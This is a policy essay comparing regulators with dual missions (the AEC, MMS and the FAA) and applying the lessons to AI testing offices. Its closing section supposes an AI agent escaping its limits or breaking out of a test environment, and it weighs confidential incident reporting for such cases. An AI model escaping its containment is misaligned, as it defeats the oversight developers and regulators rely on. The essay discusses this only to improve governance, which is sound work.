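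In June, Seaborg instead sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. It described accidents as less likely than in 1957 but the possible damage as "substantially more", and gave no figures. When an anti-nuclear campaigner asked Palfrey for the study that summer, Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was contemplated. His answer was misleading, though defensible because Beck described the update to colleagues as technically unfinished.

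The AEC's promotional mission best explains why it withheld the study, since officials objected mainly that the figures would slow the industry's growth. Military secrecy doesn't explain the decision, because the AEC had shown the drafts to companies. The estimates were uncertain, and Walker thinks that scientists lost no vital insights when the AEC withheld the study, but it could have published the estimates along with their limitations, as it had in 1957. However, the regulators went along with the decision, and an independent regulator might also have given in to the industry.

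The episode doesn't fit the simple model in the previous section, in which an agency discloses a danger that is likely to come out anyway. Many people in the industry knew about the update, and in October 1965 *The Nation* magazine accused the AEC of suppressing it. Walker suggests that officials settled for what met their short-term needs. If so, a high chance of exposure may not deter officials from concealing a danger when their immediate concern is getting a law through Congress.

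### Emergency cooling and the hearings of 1972–73

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core within about a minute, or the fuel may melt. The AEC had relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity if the fuel melted. By 1967 its experts realized that in the new, larger reactors a molten core might break through the building. Public safety then depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

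In late 1970, AEC contractors in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model had only one loop of pipes, while real reactors had two to four, so the same thing might not happen in a power plant. But the result was unexpected and cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how real systems would perform.

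The AEC kept the results from the public and, despite its legal duty, from the Joint Committee. Two committee members learned of the problem on a visit to Idaho, and the *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. One rule limited the metal casing around the fuel to 2,300°F in an accident. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had shown that the casing could become brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

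The AEC canceled funding for important fuel experiments at Oak Ridge that month, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account of the agency's critics from the 1970s. William Cottrell, who directed the laboratory's safety research, protested that "no one really knows what will happen" in a core that loses its coolant. In November, three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small activist group, visited Oak Ridge and found that the AEC's own experts largely shared their doubts.

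The AEC held public hearings on the rules from January 1972 to July 1973. The hearings took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Daniel Ford, a young economist from the activist group, testified that he was surprised by how many people inside the nuclear community rejected the official position. Critics had already publicized the failed tests, but the hearings added a public record of the disagreement among experts. The AEC then made what Walker calls small but important changes to the rules, including lowering the temperature limit to 2,200°F.

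The AEC couldn't say whether the cooling would work because the science was uncertain, but that doesn't explain why it hid the test results from Congress. Walker gives several reasons: utilities were short of power, the Joint Committee was complaining about slow licensing, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. Only the last clearly came from the AEC's promotional mission. A separate regulator would also have faced complaints about delays.

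The promotional mission better explains why the AEC had so little evidence. It had approved large reactors while spending less on the research that would have shown whether their cooling worked. When it asked for more money, the White House budget office asked why it needed safety research on reactors it was already licensing as safe. To get the money, the AEC had to admit doubts that could hurt the industry.

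Walker also gives the AEC some credit. Its interim rules meant a few plants would have to cut power, in some cases by up to 8%, and the cooling problems eventually proved solvable.

### Why Congress split the agency

The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC in the 1950s but decided that a separate regulator would struggle to find enough qualified people. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, later tried to reform the agency from within. In October 1971 he told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's battles and would act as a referee for the public. Public trust recovered little, and critics kept attacking the agency for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

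The 1973 oil embargo gave supporters of nuclear power their own reason to want a separate regulator. Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and, presumably, do it faster. Critics who thought the AEC was too lenient and officials who thought it was too slow could therefore support the same reform.

The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on October 11, 1974, split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). ERDA took over weapons and reactor development and in 1977 became part of the new Department of Energy, where some current proposals would place AI testing. The NRC got its own research office, but the national laboratories went to ERDA. The NRC could now choose which safety questions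 to study, though it still depended on the reactor developer's laboratories for many of the answers.

### How the separate regulator performed

The NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight of the industry credible. An early test came on March 28, 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained out of a reactor. The emergency cooling started as it should, but the operators misunderstood their instruments and turned it down. About half the core melted. The hearings of 1972–73 had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe rather than a small leak that could confuse operators.

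President Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. It concluded in October 1979 that the NRC, with its existing "organization, staff, and attitudes", could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It also found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived, and that the NRC focused so heavily on licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of those already running. In 1977, a valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant, as one later did at Three Mile Island, and operators had made a similar mistake, but nobody had clearly warned the operators in Pennsylvania.

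Separation had removed the legal duty to promote reactors, but many of the NRC's staff and habits came from the AEC. Licenses were still easier to count than prevented accidents, so the measurement problem described in the previous section affected the NRC too.

Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint. Devanney, who defends the AEC's dual role, argues that a regulator with no responsibility for producing power guarantees stagnation. American reactor construction slowed sharply after 1974, but the regulator was only one possible cause. Electricity demand was growing more slowly, and high interest rates made reactors expensive to finance. Licensing delays also began before the split, as the AEC's average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months by 1970.

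According to EIRP (2026), an energy policy group, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the early 2000s to prepare for a wave of new applications, but fewer arrived than expected. A shortage of regulators therefore can't explain why companies built so little in that period, although the cost of meeting the NRC's rules may have deterred some of them.

Since 2024, Congress and the White House have pushed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to give more weight to the benefits of nuclear power. Congress required a new mission statement that year, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. The White House budget office also began reviewing new NRC rules. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, which the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* notes was the first time a president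 had removed a sitting NRC commissioner. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, finds that the latest reforms have made the NRC more efficient but warns that careless changes could damage public confidence.

The NRC's legal separation from the Energy Department did not prevent this pressure. Congress had given the agency no role in promoting nuclear power, but a president who can dismiss commissioners and review their rules can still push them toward promoting it.

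### The best case for the dual role

Devanney mainly argues that somebody has to compare the harm from reactors with the harm from doing without them. If a regulator delays a reactor and a utility burns coal instead, people may die from the pollution, but a nuclear safety agency doesn't have to count those deaths. He describes an Indonesian regulator who told him that the problems of coal were not a nuclear regulator's concern. An agency responsible for both power and safety would at least have a reason to make the comparison.

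As evidence, Devanney points out that France built most of its reactors while its safety regulator sat inside the Ministry of Industry, and that those reactors have harmed no member of the public. France is a strong example of rapid construction under a dual role, but it's weaker evidence that independent regulators cause stagnation, because by his own account France separated the roles only after it had nearly finished replacing fossil fuels in its electricity supply. His other example, Japan, also built reactors quickly under a ministry responsible for energy supply. But an investigation for Japan's parliament blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

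The AEC's own history provides a better argument for combining the missions. Its laboratories discovered the problem with emergency cooling, though the agency kept quiet about it, and its regulators could consult people who designed and ran reactors. A small safety agency founded in 1954 might have had neither the laboratories nor access to such people, and might never have learned of the danger.

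### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

People discussing AI governance often bring up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a similar international body for superintelligence. It would inspect AI systems and require audits, but they did not ask it to promote AI.

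*Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) considers what AI governance can learn from the IAEA's mandate to both promote and control nuclear technology. Promotion can support control, because the IAEA's help with nuclear power, medicine and farming gives countries a reason to belong to the system and accept its inspections. An international AI body could make a similar offer, such as access to computing power for countries that allow inspectors to test their models.

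Assistance from the IAEA can also make control harder. Law and Ho cite a study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), who found that countries receiving the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Some of the knowledge for making reactor fuel also helps in making bombs. Helping a country train advanced AI models could create the same problem, since a model that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers.

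The IAEA and the AEC also had different reasons to promote nuclear technology. The IAEA depends on countries agreeing to inspections, so it needs something to offer them. The AEC could refuse a license to any company that withheld safety data, so it did not need to promote reactors to get that data. CAISI, the American testing office, is closer to the IAEA in this respect because developers give it their models voluntarily. The EU's AI Office can demand information by law, so it has less need to persuade developers to cooperate.

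## The Minerals Management Service, which sold offshore leases and inspected the rigs

The US government has a more direct stake in offshore oil than it had in nuclear power, because companies pay it for the right to drill and then give it a share of what they produce. From 1982 to 2010 one agency in the Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), sold the leases, collected the money and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. It killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history, nearly 5 million barrels over three months, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). A month after the explosion, the government announced that it would break up MMS.

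### Three jobs in one agency

MMS's first job was to study the seabed, decide which areas to offer, and sell companies leases to explore them. It also collected the government's income from oil and gas, mainly rent on leases that were not yet producing and royalties on those that were. Its third job was safety, which included approving drilling permits and inspecting rigs. According to the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021) at the University of Vermont, by 2010 MMS managed over 40 million acres of offshore leases, which supplied about 27% of American oil, and collected $13 billion a year. That income was 95% of the revenue the Interior Department collected. About 900 people worked in the program that handled offshore leasing, permits and enforcement.

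The government had combined these jobs because dividing them had gone badly. According to *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012), one Interior agency used to sell the offshore leases while another, the US Geological Survey, supervised the drilling and collected the royalties. The Survey's scientists were bad at collecting royalties, and the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies took oil without reporting it. A House committee said the division had often caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS in 1982 to fix these problems.

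### What the investigators found

The Oil Spill Commission's *Final Report* (2011), the standard account of what went wrong, concluded that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start, as Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around* reports. President Obama had appointed the commission after the spill. A rig that inspectors shut down produces no royalties, and that loss is easier to count than a prevented accident. MMS also had to consider its own survival, since Congress nearly abolished it in the 1990s. The Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's work suggests that bringing in money helped secure the agency's future.

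But the commission also found that the regulators did not know enough. Its co-chairman, Bob Graham, said they were "consistently outmatched" and the Interior Department lacked the expertise to enforce its rules, according to the public radio station KUNC (2011). Oil companies paid more, so the government struggled to hire the best people. When senior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the effort to contain the spill, both said they would hire a major oil company (Government Executive, *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill*, 2010).

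Many critics also cite a 2008 report by the department's inspector general, which found that MMS employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sex with people who worked for them. Those employees worked in a revenue program that sold oil the government had accepted in place of royalties, and they did not inspect rigs. A second report, in May 2010, did concern inspectors. It found that staff in a Louisiana office had accepted meals and hunting trips from offshore companies, though this had stopped by 2007. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people on the platforms. This looks more like capture by the industry than a conflict between missions, and moving the inspectors to a separate safety agency would not have changed their backgrounds.

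### The split, and its reversal in 2026

On May 19, 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the department to divide MMS into three. The revenue office already worked largely by itself, so it became independent quickly, in October 2010. Separating leasing from safety took a year longer because the same staff and procedures served both. In October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety.

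Only part of that division survives. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order that recombines leasing and safety in one bureau. Revenue collection stays separate, with the stated aim of avoiding future conflicts of interest. Officials of the two old bureaus keep their authority until the new director tells them otherwise, and the director has until April 2027 to decide the structure, including who runs safety enforcement.

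According to the order, having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems and made it harder to move staff to where they were needed. The offshore industry's trade association told AP that having two agencies could also lead to inconsistencies and delays. These problems are plausible, since similar ones led to the creation of MMS. The order also says that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures and not the organization of MMS. This account is incomplete, because the reviews also called for "fundamental" reforms to offshore management, including a separation of oversight, as E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* points out.

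The administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. If safety gets worse after both changes, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts caused it.

### Do regulators with other jobs perform worse?

The history of one agency can't show whether combining missions usually does harm. To find out, Carrigan compared agencies across the federal government in his dissertation, which he developed into a book (Carrigan 2017, *Structured to Fail*). From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal program, partly on whether it achieved its goals. Carrigan used the grades of 1,062 programs to give each of 144 agencies a score out of 100, giving better-funded programs more weight.

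In this sample, 38 agencies had both a regulatory program and some other kind, such as grants or research. They scored 47.9 on average, compared with 63.3 for the 11 agencies that only regulated and 56.2 for the 95 that didn't regulate at all. The combined agencies therefore scored 24% lower than the pure regulators and 15% lower than the non-regulators. (The Cato Institute gives 32% and 17%, which is how much higher the other two groups scored.)

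Taken together, the other 106 agencies scored 9 points higher than the combined ones. If the two groups performed equally well, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan accounted for each agency's funding and political leaning, and about the same when he compared agencies within the same department. But scores varied widely within each group. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen combined agency would outscore a randomly chosen other agency about 37% of the time.

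Carrigan found that combined agencies did about equally badly at regulation and at their other work, with average grades of 49.0 for regulatory programs and 48.2 for the rest. This contradicts the usual story about MMS, which implies that a combined agency neglects regulation and does its other job well. It also seems to conflict with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, in which effort goes to the task that is easier to measure. However, the grades compared programs with goals that the agencies had helped to set, so a lax regulator with modest goals could have scored well.

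Confusion about priorities explains some of the gap. In surveys of federal employees, 29% of staff at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Accounting for this difference shrank the gap by only 14%. A follow-up article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they more often have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies. MMS faced this conflict when it sold a company a lease and then had to police that company's drilling.

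None of this shows that splitting an agency would raise its score by 9 points. Governments may combine tasks when the tasks are difficult and depend on each other, and such work might go badly under any arrangement. Carrigan could not compare agencies before and after a split, because the budget office didn't regrade every program each year. He also treats a regulator that funds research the same as one that sells drilling rights, although only the second has an obvious conflict.

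### Carrigan's case against the standard story

Carrigan doubts that collecting revenue made MMS a lax regulator, though he doesn't claim that it regulated well. The revenue staff were mostly accountants near Denver, while the engineers and scientists worked mainly along the Gulf coast. The two groups' computer systems weren't fully linked, and offshore staff didn't pass on corrected production figures that the revenue staff needed to check royalties. An agency that sacrificed safety for revenue should at least have been good at collecting revenue, but Congress criticized MMS most for its revenue collection. Between 1986 and 2009, Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue collection and only seven mainly about offshore operations.

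Critics also objected that Congress let MMS keep some of the rent that oil companies paid. Carrigan replies that this rent came only from leases that weren't yet producing, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. Approving more wells would not have brought the agency more rent.

His evidence makes it unlikely that inspectors went easy on rigs to protect royalties. But it also fits a different version of the commission's account, in which the people overseeing MMS cared more about money than safety. Congress's auditors examined royalties about five times as often as offshore operations. Between 1983 and 1997, the offshore division's budget fell by 38% after inflation and its staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, while the revenue staff grew from 466 to 691. Revenue collection could therefore have weakened safety by taking money that would have paid for inspectors, even if royalties never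 influenced an inspector's decisions.

A conflict between leasing and safety is more plausible, because the same division did both. Carrigan accepts that this could have caused trouble but argues that politicians decided which job came first. In 1995 Congress reduced royalties to encourage drilling in deep water, and in 2006 it made MMS offer more than 8 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Offshore regulation was an important topic at 21 congressional hearings during the agency's first 13 years but at only one in the next 15. In 1991 Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 more of them preferred growth. A safety agency that tried to slow drilling would have had to resist Congress, the president and much of the public.

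### Which of these problems could a split cure?

Too few inspectors, technology that regulators didn't understand, and political demand for oil could each have led to the same failures as a conflict between missions.

Carrigan notes that even the agency's critics agreed it was severely understaffed. Its offshore division had about as many staff in 2009 as in 1997, although companies had increased their deepwater production. Splitting an agency gives safety a leader who can ask Congress for more staff without also having to ask for more leasing staff, but it doesn't itself add inspectors, and some money goes to a second set of managers. In 2025 the Interior Department carried out about 12,000 inspections on nearly 1,300 offshore structures, and it lists greater inspection capacity among the reforms made since the disaster. But Congress might well have paid for more inspections after such a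 large spill even if MMS had not been split.

Splitting the agency did little to reduce political pressure. Both new bureaus answered to the same Interior Secretary, and because Salazar had separated them by order, a later secretary could reunite them the same way. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission by law, which is harder to undo. Burgum's order to reunite the bureaus states that the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

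A split also would not have taught regulators or companies how to control a well in deep water. The 1995 law rewarded companies for drilling at depths where safe technology did not yet exist, and MMS knew so little that it worked with the large oil companies to develop standards. Separation might have made the lack of expertise worse, because the staff who evaluated the seabed for leasing also helped the safety regulators. The commission addressed the problem more directly by proposing to base safety decisions more on science and to pay enough to attract top technical staff.

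Separating safety oversight from an agency's other work is most useful when safety staff find a danger and managers with another goal ignore it. After the spill, some MMS scientists complained that managers deciding where to lease had given too little weight to the environmental risks the scientists had identified. These complaints are better evidence of conflicting goals than a missed inspection would be, because a shortage of inspectors can explain why nobody notices a danger but not why managers disregard one that their own scientists have reported. However, the complaints concerned leasing decisions, not the safety of a particular rig. Carrigan thinks political pressure explains the complaints. Even so, a separate safety agency could at least have published its objections.

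Another way to tell a lack of money from conflicting missions is to see what happens when an agency gets more money. Between 1997 and 2009, the offshore division's budget grew by 34% after inflation, with its leasing and environmental program growing by 50% and its regulatory program by 28%. If a lack of money had been the only problem, safety should have received at least its share of the increase. But Congress set these budgets, so they reflect its priorities as well as the agency's. Conflicting missions can also cause a shortage, as they partly did at the Atomic Energy Commission, where the division that developed reactors controlled the money for safety research.

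### What this means for small AI testing offices

CAISI, with roughly 30 staff, could fail the way MMS did even if its host agency never interfered. AI companies can also outbid the government for experts, and they release new models far faster than oil companies moved into deep water. If testers don't understand a new kind of system, they may have to rely on its developer to explain what to test, much as MMS relied on oil companies for its deepwater standards. Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would not add testers or expertise.

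If an AI testing office misses a danger, outsiders will need to know whether its staff looked for it. The office could record which tests it ran, which ones it skipped for lack of time or expertise, and what its superiors did with each serious finding. An independent inspector could then read the record. If it shows that testers never had time to run the right test, the office needs more people or better pay. If it shows that they found the danger and the host agency suppressed the finding, hiring more testers won't help, and the case for moving the office is much stronger.

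## Aviation, where safety reports go to an agency that cannot punish

In aviation, the US government has tried three remedies for an overseer with competing tasks. Congress rewrote the mission of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and airlines, to put safety first. The FAA asked another agency to collect reports of mistakes and near misses, because pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could punish them. Congress also moved accident investigation out of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA.

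American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, in a country with more than 10 million commercial flights a year, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). But in 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX as safe, and two almost new planes of that model crashed abroad in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

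### The words Congress changed in 1996

In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts how critics then attacked the FAA's two missions. Since 1958 the law had required the agency both to keep flying safe and to promote the industry. In autumn 1996 Congress passed a law with a section called "Elimination of dual mandate".

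The section did less than its title suggests. It added a new first item to the list of public interests that the FAA must consider: "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce". It struck the words "its development and" from an item about regulating air commerce, so that item kept safety as an aim but dropped the industry's growth. In another item, it replaced "promoting, encouraging," with "encouraging". The FAA therefore no longer had to promote civil aeronautics, but it still had to encourage and develop it, now "including new aviation technology".

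The House had wanted to remove promotional language from another part of the law, but the final version followed the Senate, which had only added a reference to safety. House and Senate negotiators explained that they did not mean to require "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They wanted to reassure people who might think promotion conflicted with safety.

The 1996 change did not require any office to close or any staff to move, so it is a poor test of what happens when an agency loses a mission. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators were given their own agency.

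### Why the FAA gave its incident reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the mountain. United quickly warned its own pilots, but other airlines heard nothing, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

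In May 1975 the FAA set up a program to collect such warnings. It promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them and offered to waive some penalties. But pilots who reported mistakes were still admitting them to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Reynard, who directed the replacement program, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the industry's misgivings soon became obvious. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA itself recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program.

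The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976. The system depends partly on FAA money, but the FAA never learns who sent a report unless it involves a crime or an accident. A committee from across the industry helped design the system, and the FAA's *NASA Reporting* calls this involvement a major factor in the system's success.

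### How a report loses its author's name

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the reporting process works. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant fills in a form, online or on paper, with their name and address on a strip at the top. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. They also choose some reports for closer study and may phone the reporter for details.

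The analysts then remove the names of people and companies and anything that identifies the aircraft. They date-stamp the strip, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. Other staff check the work, add the anonymous version to a public database and destroy the original, which leaves the reporter with the only proof of who filed the report.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, as evidence for a penalty. Second, when the FAA discovers the violation some other way, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the violation was accidental and the pilot's first in five years. The pilot must also show, with the returned strip, that they reported the incident within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it. This waiver does not cover incidents that reveal a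 lack of competence.

Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the names attached. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without the waiver of penalties but not without the ban on using reports as evidence. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979. Reynard believed the original, more generous version would eventually have provoked enough opposition to end the program.

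The 1996 law added a different safeguard by barring the FAA from disclosing safety information that people volunteer, if disclosure would discourage others from coming forward and secrecy is consistent with safety. This protects against publicity, but it doesn't stop the FAA from using the information itself.

### What millions of voluntary reports leave out

NASA received 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter, according to Billings, a NASA researcher. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). From these it has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, the Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

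The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and then rose again. Pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, so mistakes that break a rule probably appear more often than equally dangerous ones that don't. The program's rules also forbid NASA's analysts from asking anyone else whether a report is true.

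Limited funding restricts what NASA can learn from the reports. The program's director told InvestigateWest some years ago that the program's funding had been flat since 1997 and that staff fully processed only 20% of reports. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it depends on the FAA, airlines and airports to act on its alerts.

### An investigator that can blame the regulator

Accident investigators face a separate conflict, because they may have to conclude that the government's own rules or inspectors contributed to a crash. For decades, the agencies that investigated air accidents also had other aviation duties. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) writes in its *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* that the Commerce Department began investigating air accidents in 1926 and the Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940. In 1967 Congress created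 the NTSB to investigate accidents, but placed it inside the new Transportation Department alongside the FAA.

In 1974 Congress made the board completely independent of the department. It explained in the law that the board had to investigate accidents in industries that other agencies regulate, and that its conclusions might be critical of those agencies. A board inside the department would have had to publicly criticize the department it belonged to. Independence was meant to allow unbiased investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*.

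The board has used this freedom to criticize both Boeing and the FAA. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. The board concluded in 2014 that Boeing had not designed the aircraft to withstand the worst effects of a short circuit in the battery, and that the FAA had failed to notice. But the board can only recommend changes. Less than three years after that report, the FAA certified the 737 MAX, again missing a dangerous flaw in Boeing's design.

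Investigators who are independent of the regulator can still depend on the industry. They rely heavily on experts from companies with a stake in the outcome, and some critics want them to use government laboratories and universities instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*.

### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

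The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It used only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Before both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

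Most of what the public knows about Boeing's decisions comes from the House committee's report. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and on interviews with the program's managers. They found that Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of older 737s to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

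In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

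Boeing also had a worrying test result from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and described the outcome as "catastrophic". Federal guidance is based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. No rule required it to tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

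In August 2017 Boeing reported to a supplier that the warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the fault in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft, and it did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash. Here Boeing did break a rule. The warning wasn't essential for certification, but it was part of the design the FAA had approved, so it should have worked on every aircraft.

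### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

The law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who check for the FAA whether a design meets FAA rules. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA meant to delegate routine work and review new or safety-critical designs itself, but neither it nor Boeing had classified MCAS as safety-critical.

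At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. After a 2016 test flight, another representative worried about what false sensor readings could do to MCAS. His Boeing colleagues dismissed the concern, and he did not take it to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. A 2015 settlement had barred the two people in charge of Boeing's representatives from advocating for the company.

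Still, delegation by itself can't explain the crashes. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, as regulators do in other countries, and the people who design an aircraft often understand its most complex parts best. In 2018, near the end of a long period of safe flying, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. With the MAX, the FAA delegated the wrong tasks and didn't get enough information back.

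### Was the FAA's mission to blame?

Even if Congress had removed all promotion from the FAA's mission in 1996, Boeing would still have kept the 10-second test to itself, because the FAA's mission did not affect what Boeing had to disclose. Boeing's representatives would also still have depended on Boeing for their pay. These are failures of delegation, and a single-mission agency that delegated in the same way would have had them too.

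Some decisions inside the FAA look more like a conflict between missions. The committee found that managers had sided with Boeing against FAA engineers who had safety concerns about the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outsiders had too much influence over the agency and that this affected safety. But the committee calls the problem capture, and it gives no example of a manager who justified a decision by citing the duty to encourage aviation. Its examples also don't involve MCAS.

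The FAA's offices also communicated badly with each other, so even the information Boeing did share did not reach everyone who needed it, a problem that a narrower mission would not have fixed.

In December 2020 Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which mostly addressed disclosure and delegation. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including the ways it could fail. For critical features, the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the safety review. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with that work risk fines. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law found that Boeing had made retaliation against these employees harder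 but not impossible.

### AI has fewer companies and fewer places to hide

The situation in the United States now resembles the one before the TWA crash. A developer whose AI agent escapes its limits can fix its own systems without telling competitors, whose agents may have the same weakness. Developers can voluntarily report such control incidents to CAISI and the NSA, but they have less reason to trust either agency than pilots have to trust NASA. The NSA uses frontier models itself, and CAISI's department has already forced one developer to withdraw models.

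Copying NASA's method would solve only part of this problem. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, maintain or direct aircraft, so a report usually remains useful after NASA removes the names. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if a report describes how an agent broke out of a test environment, experts may recognize the company from the environment's design or the model's abilities. Removing those details might protect the company, but other developers would then learn little from the report. An engineer who reports without the company's permission would be even easier to identify, because only a few people may have seen the incident.

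The protections would also be less valuable in AI than in aviation. A pilot mainly fears losing a license, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. American AI developers have no federal license to lose and often have more to fear from customers, courts or a government buyer, while an engineer may mainly fear their employer. A safety agency's promise not to punish them would leave most of these fears in place, so developers would need a firewall that also binds the rest of the government.

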